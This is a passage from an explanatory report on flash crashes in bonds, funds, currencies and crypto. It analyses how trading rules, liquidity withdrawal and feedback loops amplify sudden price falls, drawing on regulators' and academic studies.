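- Under rules that followed the 2010 crash, a security pauses for at least five minutes if its price stays at a set limit for 15 seconds. For large funds the limit was 10% in the first quarter of an hour.

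Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of the 1,278 pauses that day, an average of more than three for each of the 327 products affected, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An arbitrageur could not buy a paused fund, however cheap it was. If a trader had bought one fund and sold a similar one to limit the risk, a pause in either left the trader exposed to the market. It made sense to trade less, which left prices further from their proper values.

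Pauses also slowed the recovery. Dave Nadig, a fund analyst, noted that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows, and he took this as a hint that the SEC might change the rule (*Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, 2015). Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $92 a share but the fund has fallen to $75. With a 10% limit, it can rise to $82.50 before it pauses. If it reopens near that price, the next pause comes at about $90.75. The two pauses stop trading for at least ten minutes. After 9:45 the limit narrowed to 5%, so the same climb would involve four pauses.

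The late openings in New York cannot be the whole explanation. The large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index holds no shares listed in New York, and all its holdings started trading on time. Yet according to Nadig, its price fell about as far below the value of those holdings as the iShares fund's did.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared funds that paused with funds that did not. They ranked 926 funds on each measure and split them into quarters. Funds in the quarter with the greatest loss of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest. The ratio was seven for jumps in trading volume and 21 for similarity to the S&P 500. A fund's size, usual trading volume and usual order-book depth made no consistent difference, so investors could not have identified the safe funds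 by their normal liquidity.

The result for waiting orders is more convincing than the one for volume, because the economists measured waiting orders in the first minute of trading but volume over the first hour. That hour includes trades by bargain hunters who arrived after a fund had collapsed, so some of the extra volume may have resulted from the fall. The strong link with the S&P 500 is consistent with investors rushing to sell the US market as a whole, and it remained after the economists allowed for volume and waiting orders.

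Another safeguard failed because of how it measured prices. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index should halt all US share trading for 15 minutes. SPY's holdings were down by 8% at live prices, but the published index fell by only 5.2%. The calculation followed the index's rules, which used Friday's closing price for every New York share that had not yet opened there.

The general fall came from investors selling on bad news. The extreme falls in some funds came from a shortage of buyers, which the opening and pause rules very probably made worse. In their main findings, the SEC staff did not attribute the crash to a mistaken order or a faulty trading program. According to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed in a later survey that the pause rules should change, but not on how.

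### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound crashed just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. The official account is *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), by a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The prices below come from Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform where banks trade currencies with one another.

| Time in London | Dollars per pound | What happened |
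|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.2600 | Heavy selling begins |
| 00:07:11 | 1.2494 | The gap between buying and selling prices is still normal |
| 00:07:13 | | The *Financial Times* publishes an article on France's tough line on Brexit |
| 00:07:15 | 1.24 | The Chicago exchange pauses sterling futures for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Buy offers run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | The pound reaches its low, almost 9% down |
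| 00:08 to 00:09 | 1.20 to 1.22 | Most of the loss is already reversed |
| About 00:20 | About 1.23 | Prices settle roughly 2% below the start |

The pound began falling ten seconds before the newspaper article that early reports blamed. The French president had also made his remarks in public earlier that evening. A program that scanned headlines might still have added some selling.

The BIS could not rule out a mistaken order in the 2016 sterling flash crash but found "little, if any, hard data" for one. Its committee had anonymous records from only two of the market's dozens of trading venues, so a mistake made on another venue might not have shown up. A Bank of England staff paper found a very large number of trades, most of them small, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*. The size of the trades doesn't show whether a single mistaken order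 was behind them, because Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 also reached the market in small pieces.

The amplifiers are easier to identify, and the most important was probably hedging by banks that had sold currency options. Suppose a bank has sold a client the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24. As the pound falls, the client becomes more likely to use that right and the bank stands to lose more, so the bank sells pounds in advance to protect itself. It might have sold a total of £30 million when the pound is at $1.26, £50 million at $1.24 and £70 million at $1.22. Every fall therefore forces another sale. Some options also switch on or off when the price crosses a set level, and the bank may then have to sell a large amount at once.

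UK regulators asked 12 of the most active banks how much they would have needed to sell as the pound fell. Including clients' stop orders, the total was about £3.5 billion. The two venues in the study traded just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash. Comparing the two figures overstates the forced selling, because each venue normally handles only 5 to 10% of sterling trading and the banks did not have to hedge everything immediately.

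The prices at which banks needed to sell are stronger evidence of feedback. Their need to sell was greatest as the pound fell past $1.24, where prices began to jump between trades, and it levelled off near the eventual low. If a mistaken sale had caused the crash without feedback, there would be no particular reason for the fall to weaken there.

Market makers also withdrew, for between two and 30 minutes. Some based their prices on the Chicago futures price, which became unavailable when the exchange paused trading. The currency platforms had no circuit breakers, so selling continued there with fewer buyers. The pause may therefore have deepened the fall, but BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the price moves just before it. Banks and platforms reported no technical failures.

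The night-time hour made the pound's fall worse. Bank of England staff estimated that when the price range within a minute widened by a tenth of a cent, the gap between buying and selling prices grew by 0.003 cents in the daytime and 0.02 cents at night. The estimates are imprecise because they use only four days of data, but the difference is large. Trading staff working those hours also had lower risk limits and less experience of trading the pound. In the first minute, liquidity deteriorated about as much as the night-time estimate implied. It then became much worse than that, which suggests that the quiet hour alone cannot explain how far the pound fell.

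### The yen, 3 January 2019

Japanese households have long traded currencies with borrowed money. They typically borrow yen at low interest and buy a currency that pays more, such as the Australian dollar. They lose money if the yen rises against that currency. A trader who puts down ¥100,000 and buys ¥1 million of Australian dollars loses most of the deposit when the Australian dollar falls by 7%. Before losses get that large, the deposit falls below a set level and the broker's system sells the Australian dollars and buys yen. This pushes the yen higher and brings other customers closer to a forced sale.

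The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) describes a probable case of this on 3 January 2019. Apple had just warned of weaker revenue, partly because of a slowdown in China, and the yen rose gently for about an hour. At 9:36 am in Sydney, with no further news, it rose by 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds. The Australian dollar started to fall half a minute later and lost 3% against the US dollar in two minutes, leaving it about 7% down against the yen. Around half of these moves reversed within minutes, and most of the rest over the following hour.

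Few buyers were around to absorb the forced sales. American markets had closed for the day, and many traders were still away after New Year. Japanese banks, which often act as market makers, were shut for a public holiday. Some market-making programs may have switched themselves off, and the gap between the yen's buying and selling prices widened from 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. Programs that bet on a price continuing in the same direction may have bought yen too.

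This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Reserve Bank of Australia knew from published figures that Japanese households held large vulnerable positions, but it had no records of who traded in those seconds, so it says only that automatic sales "may have been triggered at an increasing rate". It reports no sign of an error, but warns against firm conclusions about the cause because trading was spread over so many platforms.

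Earlier currency crashes make the explanation more believable. BIS lists a 4% rise in the yen in March 2011 and an 8% fall in the South African rand in January 2016. Both happened at quiet hours, and BIS counts automatic sales of Asian households' positions as one of the amplifiers in each. In the 2011 case, retail brokers' systems were shut for their daily break, so customers could not add money to avoid a forced sale. The break was routine and nothing had malfunctioned, but it forced investors to sell when they might otherwise have kept their positions.

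### Crypto, 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges apply the same kind of rule to far riskier positions. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin and never expires. Traders can take positions many times larger than the collateral they put up. The exchange's software checks each account continuously and liquidates (closes) the position when the collateral becomes too small, usually by selling into the market.

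On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and late that afternoon, after US share markets had closed, he announced an extra tariff of 100%. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 earlier in the day, was near $105,000 within half an hour of the second announcement, a fall of about 14%. Many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes and then regained much of it. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, belonging to about 1.6 million traders, and called it the largest such event on record. That figure includes the borrowed part of the positions, so traders lost much less of their own money.

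The news was real, and some fall in prices was to be expected. Liquidations amplified the fall more than anything else, through the same loop as in the yen, where forced sales lowered prices and triggered more forced sales. This effect grew stronger as market makers withdrew.

Some exchanges also used a last resort called auto-deleveraging. When forced sales cannot cover a losing trader's debts and the exchange's reserve is too small, the software closes the positions of traders on the winning side. This protects the exchange but can harm careful traders. Suppose a market maker owns $1 million of a coin and has used futures to bet the same amount that its price will fall, so its gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes that bet during a crash, the market maker still owns the coin but is no longer protected against its fall, and has good reason to sell it.

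The most disputed part of the day concerns Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Binance let customers use several unusual tokens as collateral, including USDe, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. It valued them at the prices in its own order books. When buyers disappeared from those books, USDe traded at about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on other large venues. A customer with 10,000 USDe as collateral saw its value drop from $10,000 to $6,500, and could lose a position for that reason alone. Forced sales of the tokens then lowered the prices Binance used to value other customers' collateral.

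This was a design flaw. The software valued the tokens as Binance had instructed, but the price from one emptying order book was a poor measure of their worth. Binance paid affected customers about $283 million and changed the method to also consider how much a holder could get by redeeming a token with its issuer.

Some traders blamed the flaw for the whole crash. Binance replied that the general market had reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, while the severe falls in the tokens came after 21:36. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, but others can easily check it against the public timestamps on trades. If the times are right, the valuation method cannot have caused the main fall. It added a second round of losses for people who had posted those tokens and may have slowed the recovery.

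Binance also admitted brief technical faults in parts of its platform, but said its main trading systems kept working. These faults may have stopped some customers from protecting their positions. The evidence here is weaker than for the bond market or the pound, because it comes mostly from exchanges and data firms, and no single regulator can see every exchange's accounts. But prices fell on many exchanges that did not share Binance's software or its way of valuing collateral, so a fault at one exchange is a poor explanation for the general crash.

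### The two test questions applied

In this table, a design flaw is a rule that worked as its owner wished but made the crash worse.

| Event | Would correcting one fault have prevented it? | Would it have happened if every program had worked as its owner wished? | Did a design flaw and a feedback loop both take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries, 2014 | Doubtful: no fault found, but the trigger is unknown | Probably | Doubtful: self-trading may have added to the swing |
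| Funds, 2015 | No | Yes | Yes: late openings and pauses kept arbitrageurs from correcting prices |
| Sterling, 2016 | Doubtful: a mistaken order is possible, with almost no evidence for it | Probably | Doubtful: the futures pause may have driven market makers away |
| Yen, 2019 | Doubtful: no fault reported, but few data | Probably | No flaw reported; feedback likely |
| Crypto, 2025 | No | Yes, for the general fall | Yes: Binance's valuation of collateral, though apparently after the market's low |

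## Mini flash crashes: one large order or a feedback loop

Large crashes are rare and their circumstances differ, but mini flash crashes in single securities have happened thousands of times, so researchers can count and compare them. If most of them come from programs reacting to one another, feedback is a routine part of automated trading. If most come from one large order executing against a thin order book, the feedback gain is close to zero, and these events are poor evidence of interaction effects.

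### Counting depends on the definition

Most studies identify mini flash crashes with a rule from Nanex. The price must move more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten moves in that direction before it turns back. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, applied this rule to shares on several exchanges and found 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011, at least a dozen per trading day.

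The rule does not require the price to recover. Braun and colleagues found 5,529 events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008 and followed the 100 trades after each one. About a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after one trade, but in about 30% the price had recovered less than a fifth of the move after 100 trades. Some of the events in these counts are therefore just fast price changes.

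The newest count is in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), which covers 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years.

| Period | Companies | Events | Events per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |
| 2021 without 28 January | 100 | 969 | 9.7 |

On 28 January 2021, traders who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back, and American Airlines alone had 444 events. Excluding that day, the 2021 rate was still more than 80% above the 2014 rate. In *The drift burst hypothesis* (2026), Christensen, Oomen and Renò report a growing consensus that flash crashes are becoming more frequent. The table fits that view, but it covers only a few years and the lists of companies differ, so it cannot establish a trend.

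The time limit matters little, since Henrichs and colleagues found less than 12% more events when they allowed two seconds. Other choices in defining an event matter far more. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) took the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes in 40 large stocks, which gave 45,200 events. This rule picks out one interval in a thousand however calm the market is, so the total doesn't measure how common crashes are. The average move was 0.48%, too small to meet Nanex's rule.

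How often prices are sampled can also affect whether a crash appears to contain jumps. In prices taken every five minutes, the crash of May 2010 seems to contain several very large jumps, but *Fact or friction* (2026) finds that these mostly disappear in trade-by-trade data, which show rapid but fairly continuous movement.

### Faster than a person can react

Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a regular pattern in which larger moves are progressively rarer. Prices show the same pattern over longer periods. The pattern broke down in their data when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. Very short events were also much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

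Johnson and colleagues concluded that the market enters an "all-machine phase" at timescales shorter than human reaction time. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate. The researchers explain this phase with a model in which many simple programs crowd into the same few strategies and push the price the same way.

Johnson and colleagues are surely right that people could not have intervened in an event lasting a tenth of a second, but that speed does not show that programs were reacting to one another. An exchange's computer can match one large sell order with dozens of waiting buy orders in a few milliseconds, which also produces a rapid series of lower prices. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between the explanations may require data on who made each trade.

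### Orders that sweep one exchange

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame US trading rules instead. US shares trade on many exchanges. Before accepting a worse price on one exchange, a broker has to take the best offers on the others, but can ignore offers further down their order books. With an intermarket sweep order, a broker takes those best offers and simultaneously sends the rest of the order to a single exchange, which fills it even if other exchanges have better prices.

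Suppose a broker wants to sell 1,200 shares and two exchanges have these offers to buy.

| Price offered | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 200 | 200 |
| $49.99 | 0 | 800 |
| $49.80 | 300 | 0 |
| $49.50 | 300 | 0 |
| $49.30 | 400 | 0 |

The broker sells 200 shares at $50.00 on exchange B, as the rule requires, and sends the other 1,000 to exchange A, where the last of them sell for $49.30, 1.4% lower. If the broker had also used the second offer on exchange B, the price would have fallen by one cent and the seller would have received $342 more. A real mini flash crash would need at least ten downward price moves, but the mechanism is the same.

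A broker may accept the worse price because the 800-share offer could disappear during a slower search. Golub and colleagues found that in 38% of events, nobody traded with the best offers on the public price feed. They infer that traders had cancelled these offers faster than the feed could report the cancellations.

Golub and colleagues examined the trades and quotes around 5,140 events to see how often sweep orders were responsible. The events came from September to November 2008 and May 2010, the months with the most events. US trade records mark sweep orders, so the researchers attributed an event to sweep orders if every trade carried the mark, apart from any early trades at the best available prices.

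- 67.9% of the events met this test.
- In 4.6%, an exchange had sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere to take the best offers and filled the rest from its own order book.
- 27.5% fitted neither pattern.

In one case, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs's share price fell by 1.6% over 58 trades in less than 400 milliseconds. All but the first trade were marked as sweep orders.

However, the mark shows the type of order, not the sender. Those 57 trades could have come from one seller or from several firms rushing to sell. Sweep orders made up 87% of the trades in these events, compared with 32% of volume during the May 2010 crash, according to a study that Golub and colleagues cite. The difference is too large to be chance, but firms reacting to a fall would probably also use the quickest type of order. The 67.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of events caused by a single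 sweep order.

A mini flash crash caused by a single sweep order is neither a software error nor an interaction effect. Golub and colleagues point out that these orders carry a price limit, so senders know the worst price they might get. The program does what its owner intended, and the price falls because the owner values speed over price.

### How often one jump is enough

Braun and colleagues tested the single-order explanation more directly. If one order causes a crash, most of the fall in the best buying price should come in a single step, whereas many small orders should lower it in small steps. For each event, they measured the largest single jump in the best buying price during a crash, or in the best selling price during a spike.

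| Largest single jump | Share of crashes | Share of spikes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Large enough to meet the 0.8% threshold alone | 40% | 45% |

In roughly two out of five events, a single jump was enough to cross the 0.8% threshold without any further reaction. In about one in six, the largest jump was at least 0.5% but below the threshold. If the whole move was only just over 0.8%, everything else contributed at most about 0.3 points, so the feedback gain would be no more than about 0.4. In a 2% move that began with a 0.5% jump, the gain could be as high as 0.75.

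Their records timed trades only to the second, which makes it hard to match a jump to a particular order. Henrichs and colleagues repeated the test with millisecond timestamps for 2014 and nanosecond timestamps for 2021. Across all the years, including Braun's, between 40% and 62% of events contained a jump of more than 0.5%, so the result does not seem to depend on the coarse timestamps.

The newer data also suggest that the orders behind these jumps were often not very large. Henrichs and colleagues found that the biggest jumps tended to occur after relatively few shares had traded, and that the gap between buying and selling prices had begun to widen beforehand. Apparently, modest orders were running into order books with few offers left. Most events took place shortly after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when traders routinely cancel many offers. Henrichs and colleagues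 conclude that brief shortages of liquidity explain many events better than rapid reactions do, though they do not rule out other causes.

However, a market maker's program may cancel its offers because the price has started to slip, which amplifies the fall even if a single order then causes the visible jump. Henrichs and colleagues note that the large jumps came after the events had begun, so this could have happened. They did not have the full order book, so they could not separate routine cancellations from responses to a falling price.

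A single order in one share also cannot explain events that hit several companies at once. In Braun's data, 1,015 of the 5,529 events, or 18%, happened in the same second as at least one other. On 10 December 2008, eight crashes hit the shares of six energy companies within one second. One trader selling a basket of shares could have caused them all, but so could arbitrageurs or market makers responding to a fall in one company's shares by selling the others.

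### Fast traders in single and simultaneous moves

Brogaard and colleagues could see whether high-frequency traders were buying or selling because Nasdaq had identified 26 such firms in its trading records for 2008 and 2009. The figures below come from the full study, which one of the researchers included in his doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017). Trading against the move means buying as the price falls or selling as it rises.

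| Extreme ten-second move | Share of events | High-frequency traders' average net trading per stock |
|---|---|---|
| In one stock alone | 43% | 1,296 shares against the move |
| In two or more stocks at once | 57% | 549 shares with the move |
| All events | 100% | 243 shares against the move |

On average, these firms slightly cushioned extreme moves, but their behavior depended on how many stocks moved at once. They supplied liquidity when one stock moved alone, had net trading of about zero when two moved together, and added to the move when three or more did. The size of the moves does not explain this difference, because the firms supplied more liquidity in the largest quarter of moves than in the smallest.

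The researchers attribute this to risk. A firm that buys one falling stock can spread the risk across its other holdings, but this works less well when many stocks fall together. Sokolov's text estimates how much the firms' combined positions might lose in the next ten seconds if prices moved sharply against them. The estimate rises from $936 when one stock makes an extreme move to more than $5,000 when over ten do. These amounts are small, but the increase is consistent with firms reaching their risk limits.

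Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders started these moves. In the ten seconds before each move, these traders were trading against the coming price change. But Nasdaq handled only 30 to 40% of trading in these stocks, so the traders could have been buying there while selling elsewhere. About two-thirds of the events also came from three months of the 2008 financial crisis.

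Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a different result for faster events. In 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010, they found that high-frequency traders made extreme 1.5-second moves significantly worse, while slower traders helped support prices. This disagreement is unresolved. Fast firms might sell in the first second and buy back soon afterwards, as they often did in the E-mini, which would reconcile the two studies. However, a second-by-second check in Sokolov's text shows that high-frequency traders supplied slightly more liquidity than they took throughout an average extreme move.

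In Paris, designated market makers pay lower fees and receive small payments in return for quoting prices continuously. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, studied what these firms did during 148 crashes in the shares of 37 large French companies in 2013. They identified the crashes by looking for price trends that were unusually strong compared with recent volatility. On average, prices fell 1.35% over nine and a half minutes, making these crashes much slower than Nanex's.

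In the 121 crashes that affected a single stock, market makers at investment banks bought shares as the price fell and lost an average of about €2,800 per crash. In the other 27, which belonged to two episodes affecting 13 or 14 stocks at once, they sold and roughly broke even. Bellia and colleagues estimate that the exchange's payments for supplying all the liquidity needed in a crash would have been only about €28, so selling was the rational choice. Slower traders bought instead, mostly through orders they had placed before the crash and not withdrawn in time.

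Prices also overshot more in simultaneous crashes than in single-stock crashes. In single-stock crashes, prices fell by an average of 1.41% and later recovered 0.33 percentage points. In simultaneous crashes, they fell by 2.11% and recovered 0.78 points. If the lasting part of the fall was the first move and the rest came from reactions to it, the feedback gain was about 0.23 in single-stock crashes and 0.37 in simultaneous ones. Both gains are rough estimates, because reactions may also have contributed to the lasting part, and the original sellers' own orders may have caused some of the overshoot.

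Unlike Brogaard and colleagues, Bellia and colleagues blame fast traders, mainly investment banks trading for themselves, for starting crashes. The Nasdaq records covered only independent high-frequency firms, so they would not have shown a similar role for banks in the United States. The finding about simultaneous crashes is more fragile than one would expect from the number 27, because it rests on two days, and on one of them the French government had announced new austerity measures. Still, it is consistent with the much larger American sample.

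### What small crashes imply for large ones

At least 40% of mini flash crashes can apparently be explained without any reaction after the first large jump. If every burst of sweep orders came from a single seller, the figure could be about 70%. Feedback may have contributed to the rest, but these crashes cannot simply be counted as feedback, because one seller sending many small orders would produce much the same pattern.

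Large crashes are harder to explain by a single sweep order. Such an order executes in a fraction of a second and affects one company's shares, whereas the crash of May 2010 lasted minutes and spread to hundreds of securities. Both kinds of crash involve thin order books, but a large one also requires selling that continues and spreads.

Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, found further signs that small and large events differ in kind. They looked for sudden one-minute jumps, up or down, in 300 Nasdaq stocks from January 2017 to September 2020. Events involving fewer than about five stocks mostly affected volatile, thinly traded ones. Larger events more often included heavily traded stocks such as Apple and Microsoft, which rarely jumped alone. The stocks most prone to small events were generally not the ones most involved in large events. They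 suggest that market makers and arbitrageurs withdrawing from many stocks at once may cause the larger events, but they could not test this because they had no data on who traded.

The number of mini flash crashes is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a large crash. If regulators banned sweep orders, many of the mini crashes might disappear, but high-frequency traders would still have the same reasons to stop buying when many shares fall together.

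## How sound trading rules combine into a crash

High-frequency traders who stop buying when many shares fall together are following a sensible rule, and so are the hedgers, lenders and indebted funds whose reactions enlarge a fall. The feedback gain depends on how much traders sell after a fall of a given size and how far those sales move the price. If a 1% fall prompts $10 million of sales, and those sales lower the price by another 0.5%, the gain is 0.5. Any rule that increases either quantity raises the gain, even if the rule makes sense for the firm that follows it.

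### Selling to limit a loss: October 1987

In the 1980s many US pension funds protected themselves against falling share prices with a strategy called portfolio insurance. In one simple version, a fund sets a floor for its value and holds three dollars of shares for every dollar it has above the floor. A fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. The fund is now $14 million above its floor and may hold only $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million.

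One fund can do this without moving the price much. When many do it, each fund's sales lower the value of the shares the other funds hold, so their formulas require them to sell more. Clack and colleagues describe this loop as three dependencies: the hedgers' orders depend on the last value of the share index, share prices depend on those orders, and the index depends on share prices.

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. The presidential Brady Commission found that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. Prices had fallen by about 10% late in the previous week. By Friday's close the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold about $4 billion of index futures and $2 billion of shares.

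Those sales came to about 0.2% of the value of all US shares, which seems far too little to move prices by a fifth. *Market liquidity, hedging, and crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) proposes that prices fell so far because investors could not tell whether the sellers were hedging or had learned bad news. Suppose that for every 1% the price falls, cautious buyers lower their estimate of what shares are worth by 0.8%. They see a discount of only 0.2%, so the price has to fall five times as far to attract the same purchases. If the hedgers announced their sales in advance, buyers would have less reason to suspect bad news.

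How much of the crash came from this loop is still disputed. Share prices also fell heavily in countries with little portfolio insurance, and the Dow took almost two years to regain its August 1987 peak, so part of the fall may have reflected a lasting change in what investors thought shares were worth. The case is stronger evidence that a crash can happen without high-speed trading or a software error. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people carried out the futures trades by shouting in a Chicago trading pit, and the fall lasted all day. The New York exchange's systems fell behind under record volume, which added to the confusion, but nobody has traced the selling to a bug.

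### Selling to repay lenders: August 2007

A fund that buys shares with borrowed money must cover part of their value with its own money. This margin requirement protects the lender if the price falls. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes how it produces two spirals. In one, losses force sales, which cause further losses, as also happened to crypto traders in October 2025. In the other, market turbulence leads lenders to demand more margin, which forces further sales.

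The table shows a fund that has $10 million of its own and holds $100 million of shares when prices fall by 2%.

| Situation | Fund's own money | Shares it may hold | Shares it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall, 10% margin | $10 million | $100 million | none |
| After the fall, 10% margin | $8 million | $80 million | $18 million |
| After the fall, 12.5% margin | $8 million | $64 million | $34 million |

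If selling $18 million of these shares lowers their price by 1%, the feedback gain is 0.5. The lender's extra caution nearly doubles the sale, which raises the gain to about 0.94. Investors who might otherwise buy the cheap shares often borrow too, and the same lenders may be asking them for more money.

The hedge-fund losses of August 2007 fit this pattern. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold the best-performing ones. It lost almost 7% from 7 to 9 August and regained most of that on the 10th. With the borrowing that Khandani and Lo thought realistic, a fund would have lost more than a quarter of its money in those three days. The US share market rose on the first two of them, so a general fall cannot explain the losses.

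As more funds adopted such strategies, the simulated daily profit fell from more than 1% in 1995 to little more than 0.1% in 2007. To keep their returns up, funds borrowed more and held larger positions. Each fund could measure its own debt but could only guess how many others held the same shares with borrowed money. This crash took days, so people had time to intervene, but a manager who stopped selling would have risked breaking the lender's terms.

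The simulation is indirect evidence because it shows what a typical strategy would have lost but does not identify who sold. But a fault in one firm's program would not explain why a strategy built from public prices also lost money, unless that firm's orders were large enough to move the prices of hundreds of stocks. The quick rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed prices away from what investors thought the shares were worth.

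### Market makers who offer less when prices swing

A market maker can limit its risk by offering smaller quantities when prices become more volatile. Suppose it is willing to lose $10,000 in a typical minute. If the price usually moves by 0.1% a minute, it can offer to buy $10 million of shares. If the usual move doubles to 0.2%, the same limit allows only $5 million.

With half as many offers waiting, other people's sales move the price roughly twice as far, even though the market maker has not sold anything. The indebted fund's sale of $18 million would then lower the price by 2% instead of 1%, so the gain would rise from 0.5 to 1 even if its lender did nothing. Larger price moves also make the market look more volatile, which gives market makers a reason to cut their offers again.

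The effect can spread between shares that have no other connection. Turiel and Aste note that many high-frequency firms have central risk limits that cover everything they trade. A firm that loses money on Apple may therefore withdraw its offers in a small company whose share price has not moved. Small companies' shares depend heavily on these firms for liquidity, so their order books may empty first.

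### How late messages make two market makers trade in circles

Clack and colleagues model market makers with a rule that is safe as long as messages arrive on time. Each one has a limit on its holding, say 100 contracts. Below the limit, it offers to buy just enough to finish one contract short of it:

offer to buy = 99 − recorded holding

It updates its record as the exchange confirms trades:

new holding = old holding + confirmed purchases − confirmed sales

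If the record reaches 100, the market maker stops making offers and sells 100 contracts at whatever price is available. This never happens when trades are confirmed promptly. A market maker holding nothing offers to buy 99 contracts, and if someone sells it all 99, it then offers to buy none.

Suppose confirmations arrive late and the market maker does not detect the delay. It buys 99 contracts, but its record still shows none, so it offers to buy another 99 and buys those too. When both confirmations arrive, the record jumps to 198 and the market maker starts selling.

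The next table shows the researchers' worked example with two market makers, A and B, and the limit set at 100. An outside seller has pushed B over its limit and then left the market. A has sold 98 contracts it does not own, which is within its limits.

| Step | A's recorded holding | B's recorded holding | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −98 | 198 | B sells 100 to A |
| 2 | −98 | 198 | No confirmation yet, so B sells another 100 to A |
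| 4 | 2 | 98 | The first confirmation arrives; neither sells |
| 6 | 102 | −2 | The second arrives; A is over its limit and sells 100 to B |
| 8 | 102 | −2 | No confirmation yet, so A sells another 100 to B |
| 10 | 2 | 98 | The first confirmation arrives; neither sells |
| 12 | −98 | 198 | The second arrives; the cycle starts again |

In 12 steps the two have traded 400 contracts and ended where they began. Each sale costs the seller money, because the seller accepts the buyer's lower price.

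Clack and colleagues also simulated five market makers with different limits and pricing rules and a shorter delay. Two of them started over their limits, and no outsider was trading. Within roughly a tenth of a second, the price rose by about 50% in one run and fell by about 40% in another. The direction depended on whether those two had bought too much or sold too much at the start.

Such delays do occur. The researchers cite figures showing that the Eurex futures exchange normally processed an order in 0.2 to 0.35 milliseconds but occasionally took 200 times as long. They do not expect such loops to matter much on ordinary days, when other people's trades far outnumber those inside the loop. Their model produced a price path resembling the steepest minutes of the May 2010 crash with 12 oscillating high-frequency traders, but they had to assume or estimate many of the inputs. The known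 delays that afternoon affected share quotes and trade reports, whereas the model depends on late confirmations of a firm's own trades. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that oscillation drove the crash.

A programmer could break the cycle by treating every unconfirmed offer as already filled. In the table, only A would need to do this. After step 0 it would make no new offer until the first confirmation arrived, and neither market maker would go over its limit again. The oscillation is therefore closer to a design flaw than the other loops are. However, the cautious program offers nothing while it waits, so it provides less liquidity whenever the exchange slows down, and heavy trading is often the cause of the slowdown.

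### Why a market looks calm until it does not

Portfolio insurance responds to every small fall. Many other rules, including stop orders, lenders' minimum requirements and automatic pauses, do nothing until a limit is reached and then act all at once.

In this example, ten funds each limit their losses by selling once the price has fallen by a set amount, which is 3% for the first fund, 4% for the second, and so on up to 12%. The table shows the total fall when each fund's sale lowers the price by 0.5%, and when a thinner order book means each sale lowers it by 1%.

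| First fall | Total fall, deeper order book | Total fall, thinner order book |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 13% |

In the deeper book, the first fund's sale takes the price to 3.5% below its starting point, which does not reach the second fund's limit. In the thinner book, the first fund's sale takes the price to exactly 4% below its starting point, so the second fund sells, and the chain continues through all ten funds. A slightly larger first move raises the gain from zero to 0.77, although no fund has changed its rule.

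An analyst who studied this market during years of smaller falls would have correctly measured a gain of zero for those years. Past prices do not show where firms' limits are, and firms have good reasons to keep them private, since a rival who knew them could profit by selling just before they did. The depth of the order book is easier to see, but it can shrink within seconds.

The length of the chain also depends on the spacing of the limits. If they were two percentage points apart, the chain would stop after one sale even in the thinner book. Real limits are unevenly spaced and may cluster because traders favour round prices or use similar risk models. The banks hedging sterling options in 2016 had such a cluster near $1.24. A risk model that works well for each bank can therefore make the market more fragile if most banks use it.

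### How much trading does earlier trading cause?

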